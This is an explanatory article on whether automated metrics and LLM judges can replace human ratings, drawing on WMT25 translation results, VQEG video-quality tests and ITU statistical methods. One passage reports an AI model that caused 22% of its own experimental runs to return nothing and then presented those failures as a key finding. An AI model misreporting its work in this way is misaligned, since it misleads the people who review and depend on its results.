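# When automated metrics can replace human judgment in AI evaluation

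## Human ratings, automated scores and what it means to replace one with the other

An automated evaluator is any procedure that scores an output without a person, such as a formula that compares a compressed video with the original, a suite of tests for a computer program, or a language model that grades an essay. Engineers want such procedures because asking people is slow and expensive. Someone has to recruit listeners, viewers or translators, present the samples under controlled conditions, collect the ratings, and do it all again for the next version of the product. Telephone companies, broadcasters and translation researchers have spent decades trying to predict the ratings that a panel of people would give. AI developers are now trying to do the same for chat answers, professional documents and harmful behaviour.

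Most older automated evaluators are metrics, which are fixed formulas or trained predictors that return a number. A full-reference metric compares the output with the undamaged original, while a no-reference metric uses only the output. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare AI systems' outputs. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with points attached. Human graders use rubrics, and an LLM judge's prompt often contains one.

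A publisher choosing between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a dedicated translation system, to translate English texts into Icelandic could make a different choice depending on whether they used automated scores or human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports both for the 2025 edition of an annual machine translation competition. For the automatic ranking, the organisers combined several metrics and LLM judges into one score, where 1 is best. Shy-hunyuan-MT got 1.0 and Gemini 1.8. Five professional translators then marked the errors in a selection of the translations and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Gemini averaged 77.6 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 63.2.

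A publisher who trusted the automatic ranking would have bought the worse system. This is a false ranking, in which the automated evaluator puts A above B but the human test finds B significantly better. It probably happened because the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it to score well on evaluators closely related to those used in the ranking. The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic results might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and that the human results would supersede the automatic ones.

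### How a panel produces a number

The translators' scores are a human criterion, which means the ratings that an automated evaluator has to reproduce, together with the question, raters and conditions that produced them. In sound and video, the criterion usually comes from a subjective test, in which a panel of people rates the quality of media samples under controlled conditions. *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, covers several ways to ask the question. Viewers can rate a clip by itself, rate how much it has deteriorated from the original, rate it against another version, or pick the better of two.

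*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) describes the most common way to collect human ratings. Each person watches or listens to a file and votes 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). The average of the votes is the mean opinion score (MOS). For example, votes of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 give a MOS of 3.6.

The number of raters depends on the field. Pinson's *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* gives a minimum of 15 viewers under the main broadcasting standard and 24 under a newer one for internet and mobile video, with a separate MOS for each clip. Speech tests often use six or eight listeners per recording, then average the ratings for all recordings from one telephone system into a single MOS.

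Raters disagree even when all of them do the job properly. Part of the reason is that they can only vote in whole numbers. If a file's true quality is 3.3, a single vote misses by at least 0.3 and the average of two votes by at least 0.2. With three votes, the error can shrink to about 0.03. Some raters are also stricter than others, and a few will give such a file a 2 or a 5 instead of a 3 or a 4. Disagreement tends to be widest in the middle of the scale and has to disappear at the ends, since a panel can only average 5 if everybody votes 5. Pinson, who analysed about 90 sets of ratings, treats this randomness as expected behaviour, not as a defect that better instructions would fix.

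### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the automated evaluator and the humans reach the same verdict. If both pick the same winner in 8 of 10 pairs of chat answers, agreement is 80%. This measure makes an evaluator look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose people label 10 of 100 messages harmful. A program that labels every message harmless agrees with them 90% of the time, and so does a program that flags 10 messages as harmful, 5 of them correctly.

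Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that flags 10 messages, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. For the program that flags nothing, chance agreement is 0.90 and kappa is zero.

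For numerical scores, Pearson correlation measures how closely the human and automated values follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so only the order counts. Both run from −1 to 1. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, and it gives the typical size of an error in the units of the scale. Three invented metrics for four video clips show how these statistics can differ.

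| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Pearson | Spearman | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's MOS | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Metric A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Metric B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Metric C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Metric A scores every clip a full point too low, which doesn't affect either correlation. Metric B ranks the clips correctly but gives three quite different clips similar scores. Metric C has the smallest error but is the only one that ranks a pair incorrectly, placing clip 1 above clip 2. Someone choosing between two video encoders would want a different metric from someone who has promised customers a MOS of 4.

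### Single outputs, whole systems and the range of quality

Item-level agreement is agreement on single outputs, such as one clip or one paragraph, while system-level agreement is agreement on the average quality of whole systems. A metric can agree poorly with human ratings on single outputs but very closely on system averages, because averaging cancels random error. If a metric typically misses the human score of a paragraph by 20 points out of 100, too high as often as too low, the typical error of its average over 400 paragraphs is 20 / √400, or one point.

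Errors cancel out over many paragraphs only if they are unrelated to which system wrote the text. A metric that overrates one system's style by 15 points will still do so after a million paragraphs, although a modest number of human ratings can reveal the bias and help correct it. WMT25 had a drastic case in translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first in the automatic ranking but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. A metric with no information about the intended language would probably miss that error in every paragraph.

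System-level correlation also depends on which systems are in the comparison. The Icelandic translators scored 18 systems, from Gemini at 77.6 down to a small Llama model at 10.5. Across all 18, the Spearman correlation between the automatic and human scores is about 0.95. Among the four systems the translators scored highest, which are the ones a buyer would be choosing from, it is −0.4, although four systems are too few for the exact figure to mean much.

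Suppose a metric equals true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For samples whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, its correlation with true quality is 1 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.89. For samples that are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.51, even though the metric is just as accurate. Pinson therefore cautions against reading a low correlation as proof of a bad metric. It is at least as easy to mistake a high correlation for proof of a good one, because a handful of terrible samples in a test will produce a high correlation for almost any metric that can detect them.

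### The agreement ceiling

Noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation with a metric, just as noise in the metric does. Even a perfect metric would have a correlation below 1.0, because the MOS is only an estimate of quality. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement that any automated evaluator can be expected to reach, given that noise. Pieper and Voran derive it from few assumptions, mainly that votes converge on a file's true quality as more people vote.

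Imagine an oracle that knows the true quality of every file. No metric can do better, so the oracle's correlation with the MOS is the ceiling. MOS values differ from file to file partly because the files differ in true quality and partly because votes scatter. Averaging over several voters divides the variance of the scatter by their number:

Var(MOS) = Var(true quality) + vote variance / number of votes

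"Vote variance" here is the variance of the individual votes for one file, averaged over the files. Since the scatter is unrelated to true quality, the covariance between the oracle and the MOS is just Var(true quality). Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which leaves:

maximum correlation = √[ Var(true quality) / ( Var(true quality) + vote variance / number of votes ) ]

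If true quality and votes each have a variance of 0.8, the ceiling on correlation is √(0.8 / 1.6) = 0.71 with one vote per file, √(0.8 / 1.0) = 0.89 with four votes, and √(0.8 / 0.833) = 0.98 with 24. RMSE has a matching floor of √(vote variance / number of votes per file), which in this example falls from 0.89 points to 0.45 and then 0.18.

These figures are realistic. In 18 tests of speech, images and video, Pieper and Voran found average vote variances between 0.42 and 0.93. Nobody can observe true quality, so they estimated its variance by subtracting the part due to votes from the variance of the MOS. The resulting ceilings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with the lowest for a speech test that had only 3.5 votes per file. A metric that reaches 0.86 on that test has little room to improve, and a result of 0.95 would need explaining. The formula gives an expected value, so a metric can occasionally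 exceed the ceiling by luck. It can also do so if it was trained on the same ratings used to test it, because it can fit their noise.

By the same algebra, the correlation between two independent panels of equal size is the square of the ceiling. In the example, two single raters correlate at 0.50, while the oracle correlates with either of them at 0.71. An automated evaluator can therefore agree with a person better than a second person does without being exceptional, since the average of four other ordinary raters would correlate with that person at 0.63.

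The formula covers only random scatter. If the whole panel shares a bias, adding votes will make the result converge on that bias, and the calculation will count it as true quality.

### What the score is for

The ITU standard on video tests distinguishes between human tests used to select algorithms, to rank systems and to evaluate the quality level during a connection. Automated evaluators also need to be assessed separately for each purpose, because good evidence that an evaluator works for one may be worthless for another.

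Monitoring one system for a drop in quality is the least demanding use of a metric. A streaming service that computes the same metric every hour is comparing its system with its own past, so any constant bias in the metric cancels out. The service needs to know that the metric falls when the faults seen in practice occur, and how large a fall must be to indicate a real drop in quality. Pinson objects to treating every change in a metric as significant, and calculates confidence intervals for metrics instead.

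Ranking systems requires more of a metric, which must order close competitors correctly and not favour one way of building a system over another. A correlation across a wide range of systems, like the 0.95 for Icelandic, is weak evidence that a metric does either. The rate of false rankings is more informative, though it need not be zero, since a single viewer typically ranks 10 to 13% of pairs the wrong way round.

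Even with human raters, it is difficult to certify an absolute level of quality, such as a MOS of 4 for a telephone line. When laboratories repeat each other's tests, they reproduce the order of the samples and the relative distances between them, but not the MOS values, and Pinson concludes that fixed MOS thresholds are unreliable. In one study, viewers rated the same photographs on an HD monitor and a 4K monitor. The order hardly changed, but the scores of the high-quality images differed by about 0.2 points. The absolute scores a metric predicts therefore depend on which set of ratings it was fitted to.

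The best system in a ranking may still fail an absolute standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models everyday tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and assessed the results by its standards for employees. The two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. The team had excluded one basic chart-making task because a model could already do it acceptably. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

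The most demanding use of an automated metric is as a target for tuning or training. Optimisation pressure, the effect of choosing, tuning or training systems to raise an automated score, changes the kind of output being scored. A metric may agree with translators on ordinary translations, which contain familiar kinds of errors, but training to raise the score will also produce whatever the metric overrates. Earlier agreement with people does not prevent this, so human raters need to assess the optimised outputs too.

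WMT25 did this, though not as a clean experiment, because there was no otherwise identical version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without metrics. Kocmi and colleagues saw other systems drop similarly from the automatic ranking to the human one, and at least some of these had used metrics in training or to select their output. Shy-hunyuan-MT still translated well despite the pressure, and human raters placed it second from English into Czech and from English into Russian.

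### When people are the wrong criterion

Human ratings are not always worth reproducing. The WMT25 raters for English–Ukrainian spent 0.3 seconds per word of source text, or 200 words a minute. That is an ordinary reading speed, but the task involves reading two texts and marking the errors in one of them. The raters for Russian took five times as long. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict how well raters agreed with one another. This is only partly reassuring, because hurried raters can agree on a superficial impression.

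Agreement among raters ranged from a correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya. In Maasai, the winning system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. The organisers take this as a sign that translation into Maasai is still largely unusable. But the raters agreed so little that the low scores may reflect unreliable ratings as much as poor translations.

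A researcher with experience in human translation rechecked the official ratings for Serbian. Raters had missed some non-existent words and marked errors in some correct passages. In some other passages, they had marked every word as an error only because the text was in Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic, and they had given those passages scores ranging from 10 to 90 points. The researcher rated 40 documents again. Gemini still ranked first, but two high-ranked systems now seemed overrated and one low-ranked system seemed underrated. Because only one person rated this small sample, the check shows that the official ratings can be wrong but doesn't establish a definitive ranking.

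Expertise affects what raters notice. Pinson found no evidence that experts and lay viewers rank samples differently. In tests with medical and denoised video, however, experts judged two samples equivalent 20 to 40% less often than lay viewers did, so a lay panel may report a tie where a specialist would see a difference. The danger is greater with written work, because readers who don't check a polished text can miss its faults. One of the models that Hong and colleagues tested set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study, which could easily have impressed a reviewer who read only the write-up.

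In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Reiter proposes judging every evaluation, human or automated, by how well it predicts quality in real use. By that standard, Reiter thinks an LLM judge can replace most ratings by crowdworkers and students, partly because these raters seldom resemble the system's users and partly because many of these studies are badly designed or carried out. It can replace only some of the error marking done by specialists, and only after specialists have worked out what to look for. Reiter wrote this in 2024 and expected language models to get better at such marking, so they can probably replace more of it now. The case for replacement does not extend to trials of a system's effects in the world, because these do not measure anyone's opinion of the output. For example, Reiter and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial of a computer system meant to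 help people stop smoking and found that it did not work.

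## Television picture quality: a blind test of metrics against viewers

By the late 1990s, digital compression was widely used in television, and engineers wanted to measure the damage it did without convening a panel of viewers for every change of encoder. Several laboratories had built metrics to do this. The laboratories had very few rated clips to work with, and each had its own evidence that its metric worked. In October 1997, engineers from broadcasters, telephone companies and research institutes met in Turin and formed the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) to test the metrics independently and advise the ITU on which, if any, to standardise.

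VQEG recommended no metrics after its first television test, reported in 2000, but after its second, reported in 2003, it considered some good enough for international standards. The metrics had improved in the meantime, but VQEG had also changed the design of the test, which probably contributed a good deal to the result.

### PSNR, the formula to beat

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a full-reference metric that measures how far the pixels of a processed video are from those of the original. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255. To compute PSNR, subtract the original brightness from the processed brightness at every pixel of every frame, square the differences and average them. This gives the mean squared error (MSE), and then:

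PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The result is in decibels, and higher is better. If every pixel is wrong by 5 levels, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR is 34.2 dB. If every pixel is wrong by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB.

PSNR does not depend on whether a viewer can see the errors. If a quarter of the pixels are wrong by 10 levels and the rest are perfect, the MSE is again 25 and the PSNR 34.2 dB, whether the errors are scattered over a hedge or concentrated in a newsreader's face. If a system shifts the whole picture sideways by a pixel, PSNR can fall steeply even though the viewer sees the same picture.

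*Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics* (Pinson, 2020) adds that PSNR performs poorly on transmission errors and depends heavily on the scene. Correcting it by a different constant for each source clip improves its accuracy. PSNR is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two encodings of the same football match than for comparing a football match with a cartoon.

### Ten models and 26,715 votes

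*Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) covers ten metrics, or "models", that their developers had submitted by August 1998. The developers included NASA, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and the US telecommunications agency NTIA.

Many of the models imitated human vision. The one from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, separated the video into colour channels like those of the visual system and split these by frequency and orientation. It then discounted errors that a busy pattern would hide and added up the rest. NTIA's model compared the amount of edge detail, motion and colour in the original and processed video. Because blurring removes edges and blocky compression adds them, the model penalised both losses and gains in edge detail. VQEG later added PSNR as a point of comparison.

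Independent laboratories chose 20 source clips, ten in the European television format (625 lines) and ten in the American one (525 lines). Developers received the clips only after submitting their models. VQEG as a whole chose the 16 video systems that would process the clips, but the independent laboratories set the encoders and kept the settings secret until the models had been submitted. The laboratories also recomputed the models' scores on 32 random clips and checked that the results were within 0.1% of the developers' figures. Without such precautions, a developer could adjust a model until it fitted the test clips, and its agreement with viewers on those clips would then be poor evidence of how well it would agree with them on others.

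The systems ranged from studio-quality compression at 50 megabits per second to a low-rate codec at 768 kilobits per second. Some added transmission errors, and one copied the clip repeatedly on analogue tape. VQEG feared that viewers who saw the whole range would give all the better clips similar scores, so it ran separate experiments for high and low quality in each television format, four in all. Each experiment used ten sources and nine systems, or 90 combinations.

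Eight laboratories in Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia recruited 297 non-expert viewers. Viewers watched the original and processed versions of an eight-second clip in random order, without knowing which was which, and then watched both again. They marked the quality of each version on a line from "bad" to "excellent". The human criterion was the difference between the two marks, averaged over viewers. The laboratories collected 26,715 votes, and VQEG excluded ten viewers whose ratings were incomplete or erratic.

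VQEG reported results for nine of the ten models. The tenth, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, was a no-reference model for monitoring MPEG compression. Its developers ran it on only eight of the 16 systems because the others produced faults it could not measure. Without its results, the test gave no evidence about metrics that have to work without the original video.

VQEG compared the nine models' scores with viewers' scores using four statistics: two versions of Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, and the share of clips on which a model missed the viewers' score by more than twice its standard error. On all three correlations, eight models were statistically equivalent to one another and to PSNR. The ninth was worse; it was an unfinished version that a European research project called TAPESTRIES had put together in less than a month. On the share of large misses, one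 model did significantly better than two others, but none did significantly better than PSNR. VQEG concluded that no metric in the test could replace a subjective test and recommended none to the ITU.

Most of the developers had an explanation for their model's errors. The Dutch and Swiss telephone companies KPN and Swisscom had trained theirs almost entirely on European-format video, and its accuracy dropped on the American format, but they found that refitting the weights restored it. Tektronix and Sarnoff traced their few large errors to the low-rate codec, which they had never meant the model to cover. Some of these explanations are surely right, and several developers had already corrected the fault. But it is easy to fix a model once the viewers' ratings are known, and only another blind test can show whether the fix works on new material.

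NTIA explained that its model captured nearly all the variation in average quality between video systems, but predicted damage that viewers did not see in particular scenes with a lot of fine detail. This is another case where system-level agreement was better than item-level agreement. VQEG's statistics were about single clips, whereas a broadcaster choosing an encoder would care more about the averages.

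### Why models of vision did no better than PSNR

VQEG was surprised that PSNR did so well, because more elaborate models had beaten it in earlier, smaller studies. One possible reason for the difference is that those studies contained a limited mixture of faults, to which the developers had tuned their models. The 2000 test had a much wider mixture, and the models did worse on it, while PSNR did about as well as it always had.

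VQEG had also aligned each processed clip with its original and corrected its brightness before anyone computed a score. Misalignment is one of the worst problems for PSNR, so this preparation removed a handicap it would have had in practice. All the viewers watched from the same distance on monitors of about the same size, so models that can adjust for viewing conditions had no advantage.

The statistics also made a finding of no difference likely. "Statistically equivalent" meant that VQEG had failed to find a difference, and it had only four correlations per model to compare, one from each experiment. The split into high and low quality also narrowed the range of quality, which lowers every correlation. Pinson calls the experiment's design flawed for this reason. The 2000 results are good evidence that none of the models was much better than PSNR over all these conditions, but weak evidence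 that the models were equally good.

### The second attempt

VQEG's second *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) describes a test with a narrower scope than the first. It covered only digital television sent to homes, at 768 kilobits to 5 megabits per second, and dropped the analogue tape and transmission errors. Each format now had a single experiment, with a wider range of clips, from very low to very high quality. The models also had to align the video themselves, as they would have to when customers used them.

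Ten organisations expressed interest, and six finished. Sixty-six viewers at two laboratories rated the clips in the American format, and 27 viewers at one laboratory rated those in the European format.

Developers again received the test material only after they had submitted their models to the independent laboratories, but not all of it was new. In each format, nine of the 64 planned combinations paired a source clip and a video system that were both from the 2000 test, and VQEG had arranged to release that test's data. The Brazilian research centre CPqD and Chiba University in Japan had both used the data to develop their models. Most of the test was still unseen, however, and Chiba's model came last despite its use of the earlier data.

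The table gives each model's Pearson correlation with the viewers' ratings, after VQEG fitted a curve to allow for differences in scale. The "error ratio" compares each model's error with that of a perfect model.

| Model | American format: correlation | American format: error ratio | European format: correlation | European format: error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 0.938 | 1.26 | 0.886 | 1.34 |
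| BT | 0.937 | 1.26 | 0.779 | 1.65 |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 1.59 | 0.870 | 1.39 |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 1.68 | 0.898 | 1.30 |
| PSNR | 0.804 | 1.80 | 0.733 | 1.77 |
| NASA | 0.759 | 1.96 | 0.884 | 1.35 |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 2.22 | 0.703 | 1.85 |

A perfect model would predict the average rating of every clip exactly, like the oracle behind the agreement ceiling, but it would still miss individual ratings because viewers disagree. VQEG divided each model's squared error on the individual ratings by the perfect model's. A ratio of up to about 1.07 in the American format, or 1.12 in the European, could be due to chance. The lowest ratio for any model was 1.26, so every model was statistically worse than the perfect one.

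The same method did separate the models. NTIA and BT were significantly better than the rest in the American format. In the European format, CPqD, NTIA, NASA and Yonsei were significantly better than the other two. PSNR was significantly worse than the best models in both formats.

Only NTIA's model was in the leading group in both the American-format and European-format experiments. BT's model practically tied for first place in the American format but was only a little better than PSNR in the European one. NASA's model did worse than PSNR in the American format but was among the leaders in the European one. Both experiments tested compressed television at similar bit rates, so the models' performance changed a lot for what looks like a small change in material. VQEG found the two sets of results so different that it refused to pool them.

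VQEG also reported a cruder calculation, in which two correlations counted as different only if they were 0.35 apart in the American format or 0.55 apart in the European one. By this standard all six models would be equal, including NTIA's at 0.938 and Chiba's at 0.681. The calculation seems to leave out a step, because its formula gives the standard error of correlations after a transformation that stretches the scale near 1. VQEG had described this transformation in 2000, but here it applied the formula to the raw correlations. After the transformation, the NTIA and Chiba correlations are 0.89 apart, far more than 0.35.

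PSNR's results varied between laboratories. BT, NTIA and Yonsei each calculated it, using their own methods to align the clips. Before any curve fitting, the strength of its correlation with viewers' ratings in the American format was 0.61 in BT's version, 0.70 in NTIA's and 0.79 in Yonsei's. The alignment probably accounts for the differences. NTIA also used a peak brightness of 235 instead of 255, but that shifts every score by the same 0.7 dB, which doesn't change the correlation. VQEG used Yonsei's version for its full analysis, so the best models beat the strongest of the three versions.

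The viewers' ratings were very consistent. One of the American-format laboratories tested university students in groups. The other used older equipment and tested consumers aged 20 to 75, one at a time. Their average ratings of the clips still correlated at 0.97, so even the leading models had room for improvement.

VQEG nevertheless advised that some of the models were good enough for international standards, and the ITU standardised four. Since none had matched the perfect model, they had to beat PSNR instead. According to *New Statistical Methods* (Pinson, 2025), standards bodies still use PSNR as the baseline. International experts agree that this cannot be justified, because PSNR does not model perception, but they have no better option, and its flaws are at least familiar from long use in codec development. Beating PSNR does not settle whether a metric should be used in place of a panel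 of viewers.

### How large a difference has to be

An engineer who sees a metric fall by 0.1 can learn little from a correlation about whether viewers would notice. The ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004), also known as Recommendation BT.1676, describes how to find a metric's resolving power. Resolving power is how far apart two scores must be before one can be confident that viewers would rate one clip worse than the other.

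The calculation starts with a table that lists each clip's metric score and the number, mean and variance of its ratings. The next step is to put the ratings and scores on a common scale from 0 (no visible damage) to 1 (the most damage). For the scores, this means fitting a curve that may bend but must never change direction, so that the clips stay in the same order.

The next step is to take every possible pair of clips. With 64 clips there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. For each pair, one divides the difference between the viewers' mean ratings by its standard error:

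z = (mean rating of clip 1 − mean rating of clip 2) / √( variance 1 / number of ratings 1 + variance 2 / number of ratings 2 )

Clip 1 is always the one the metric scores as more damaged. A large positive z means the viewers clearly agreed with the metric, and a large negative z means they clearly found clip 2 worse. The normal distribution converts z into a probability that clip 1 really is worse. A z of 0 gives 50%, and 1.64 gives 95%.

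The next step is to sort the pairs into 19 overlapping bands by the difference between their metric scores, then average the probabilities in each band. The average will be near 50% for pairs with almost the same score and should rise as the scores move apart. The resolving power is the score difference at which the average reaches a chosen level, typically 95%.

VQEG used the method in its 2003 test, reading the values off the plots by eye. In the American format, NTIA's model had a resolving power of 0.21, about a fifth of the whole scale, and PSNR's was 0.31. The scores of two closely competing encoders will often differ by less than that, and then a buyer cannot tell from the metric which one viewers would prefer.

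### Four outcomes for a pair of clips

Resolving power is a single average. The ITU's document also includes a way to count the different kinds of mistake a metric makes. The viewers' ratings put each pair of clips into one of three classes: the first is better, the second is better, or there is no significant difference. The metric does the same, with any difference below a chosen threshold counting as a tie. Comparing the two gives four possible outcomes:

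- A correct decision, when the metric and the viewers agree.
- A false tie, when viewers see a difference and the metric does not register one.
- A false differentiation, when the metric separates two clips that viewers rate the same.
- A false ranking, when the metric puts the clips in the opposite order to the viewers.

The ITU considers the false tie generally the least harmful error and the false ranking the worst.

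In an invented example, 24 viewers rate each of four clips, and the individual ratings of each clip have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the damage scale. The viewers' averages are 0.20 for clip A, 0.24 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.60 for D. The metric gives A 0.22, B 0.40, C 0.28 and D 0.46. The standard error of a difference between two viewer averages is √(0.15²/24 + 0.15²/24) = 0.043. The ITU's example program treats viewers as distinguishing two clips if z, the difference divided by its standard error, is at least 1.6, which here requires a difference of about 0.07. The metric's threshold in this example is 0.10.

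| Pair | Viewers' difference | Viewers' verdict | Metric's difference | Metric's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | tie | 0.18 | A better | false differentiation |
| A and C | 0.25 | A better | 0.06 | tie | false tie |
| A and D | 0.40 | A better | 0.24 | A better | correct decision |
| B and C | 0.21 | B better | 0.12 | C better | false ranking |
| B and D | 0.36 | B better | 0.06 | tie | false tie |
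| C and D | 0.15 | C better | 0.18 | C better | correct decision |

The metric overestimates the damage to clip B, which causes the false differentiation, the false ranking and one of the false ties. Raising the threshold to 0.20 removes the false ranking and the false differentiation but makes four of the six pairs false ties. With no threshold, four decisions are correct, but the false ranking and the false differentiation remain.

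No threshold suits every purpose. Someone who will do more testing before buying an encoder can accept a few false rankings, while someone who will act on the metric alone may prefer a lot of ties. The ITU suggests choosing the threshold that gives the most correct decisions, or weighting each type of error and minimising the weighted total. When VQEG picked the threshold with the fewest errors for each model in the American format, NTIA's model was still wrong on about 18% of pairs, PSNR on about 32% and Chiba's on about 41%.

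According to the ITU, such results apply directly to the clips and ratings in the data, and give a reasonable estimate only for similar uses. It wants anyone proposing a metric to list the conditions in which the metric has reached the stated accuracy, those in which it fell short, and those in which nobody has tested it. The gap between the American and European results in 2003 suggests that "similar" should be interpreted strictly.

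### Metrics that are worth one viewer, or three

Pinson thinks that resolving power makes metrics look worse than they are. The method tests each pair of human averages separately for significance but holds the metric to one fixed margin for all pairs, which favours the humans. The result also depends on incidental features of the experiment, such as the number of viewers and the range of quality, and the method assumes that the panel is always right. By this standard, even the best metrics seem to have hardly any practical value, and the industry has quietly ignored the method.

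The complaint about perfect panels is a strong one, because a panel's scores must also differ by some margin before the difference is reliable. Pinson calculated how far apart two mean opinion scores on the usual five-point scale must be for 95% of such pairs to be significantly different. In a well-run test, the gap is about 0.5 points with 24 viewers, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six. Even a panel of 24 therefore needs a gap of about an eighth of the scale, which makes the fifth needed by NTIA's model look less bad, though the two figures come from different experiments and methods.

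Pinson instead proposes comparing a metric with what people would otherwise do. At most companies that don't use a metric, a couple of engineers look at some clips and decide, without running a proper subjective test. To estimate how often this goes wrong, Pinson reused the votes from VQEG's 2000 test. Its narrow range of quality had spoiled it for comparing metrics but was useful here, because people mostly argue about systems that are close in quality. Pinson drew one or more viewers at random from one laboratory to represent the engineers, and 24 from the other three to serve as the proper test.

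A single viewer gave a false ranking for 11.4% of pairs on average, two viewers for 8.5%, three for 6.8%, six for 4.4% and twelve for 3.0%. Individual viewers ranged from 3% to 30%. Pinson found that two laboratories running proper tests of the same clips contradict each other on only about 0.15% of pairs, excluding one exceptional comparison in which viewers may have swapped their marks on the paper forms.

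Proper tests appear about 75 times as reliable as a single viewer in these figures. Much of that advantage comes from the laboratory's option to declare a tie when the evidence is too weak for a ranking, whereas the simulation counted any difference in a single viewer's marks as a verdict. In Pinson's earlier figures for well-designed tests, one laboratory found a significant difference where the other did not in 19% of pairs.

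Pinson expresses a metric as a number of viewers by treating it like the engineers. Any difference in the metric's score counts, but the human verdict is a tie unless the mean opinion scores differ by more than 0.5. Pinson then counts the metric's false rankings and finds the number of viewers who make about as many.

Pinson applied this to eight metrics, identified only by letters, from a VQEG validation of metrics for multimedia video that ended in 2008. The data came from 13 experiments, each with 24 viewers and most with 166 clips. The best metric had 6% false rankings, which made it equivalent to about three viewers. PSNR was equivalent to one. Two metrics, with false rankings for 19% and 22% of pairs, did worse than one viewer, so an engineer would have done better to watch the clips than to use either of them. Both still did better than chance. Viewers distinguished about 73% of the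 pairs, so tossing a coin would have produced about 36% false rankings.

In a later VQEG test of metrics for high-definition television, the best metric was again equivalent to three viewers and PSNR to one. One of the five submitted metrics did worse than a single viewer. No metric in either test could replace a pilot study with six people.

The question of how accurate a metric needs to be comes up in every ITU discussion of new metrics, and Pinson has since suggested using a single viewer as the standard. A no-reference metric, for example, would be good enough if its error rate matched one person's. That is a sensible minimum for monitoring thousands of streams that nobody would otherwise watch, but a low standard for purchasing decisions, because the metric would pick the worse of two clips about one time in nine.

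### Passing for a laboratory

A metric can make fewer errors if its user ignores small differences in its scores. Pinson's other method is to look for a margin, below which differences are ignored, that reduces the metric's errors to a level seen between laboratories, and then check whether the metric still makes enough correct decisions.

The limit on errors comes from comparing laboratories that ran the same test. The laboratories contradicted each other on at most about 1% of pairs. On at most 31%, one found a difference and the other a tie. Half of these correspond to false differentiations and half to false ties, so Pinson allows a metric's false rankings and false differentiations to total 1% + 15.5% = 16.5% of pairs. The metric's confidence interval is the difference in score at which these errors fall to that level.

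A very wide margin would satisfy this limit by calling nearly everything a tie, so the metric must also agree with the viewers often enough. The shares of agreed rankings and agreed ties depend on how varied the clips are, but between laboratories they rise and fall against each other in a regular way. Pinson combines them into one number:

agreement index = √(share of correct rankings) + 1.2 × (share of correct ties)

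Pairs of laboratories scored between 0.91 and 1.05. A metric that reaches 0.91 while using its confidence interval counts as equivalent to a subjective test.

In Pinson's 2020 analysis of the multimedia data, the best metric needed a margin of 0.48 on a scale from 1 to 5. With that margin, it ranked 59% of pairs correctly and correctly called 13% ties, so it passed with an index of √0.59 + 1.2 × 0.13 = 0.92. PSNR ranked 48% correctly and correctly called 15% ties, and it failed with an index of 0.87. Three of the eight metrics passed. A fourth scored 0.9088, about 0.001 short of passing, and Pinson notes that dropping a few awkward clips might have changed the result.

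This definition of equivalence is fairly generous. Because the limit covers two kinds of error together, a metric can have more than 1% false rankings if it has fewer false differentiations. The best metric passed with 2% false rankings, whereas two well-run laboratories typically contradict each other on 0.17% of pairs. Pinson regards anything above 1% between laboratories as a sign that they did something differently. Pinson also calculated a stricter version that limits false rankings to 1% and false differentiations to 10%. The best metric passed that too, but its margin grew to 0.80 points, and with that margin it could rank only 51% of the pairs correctly.

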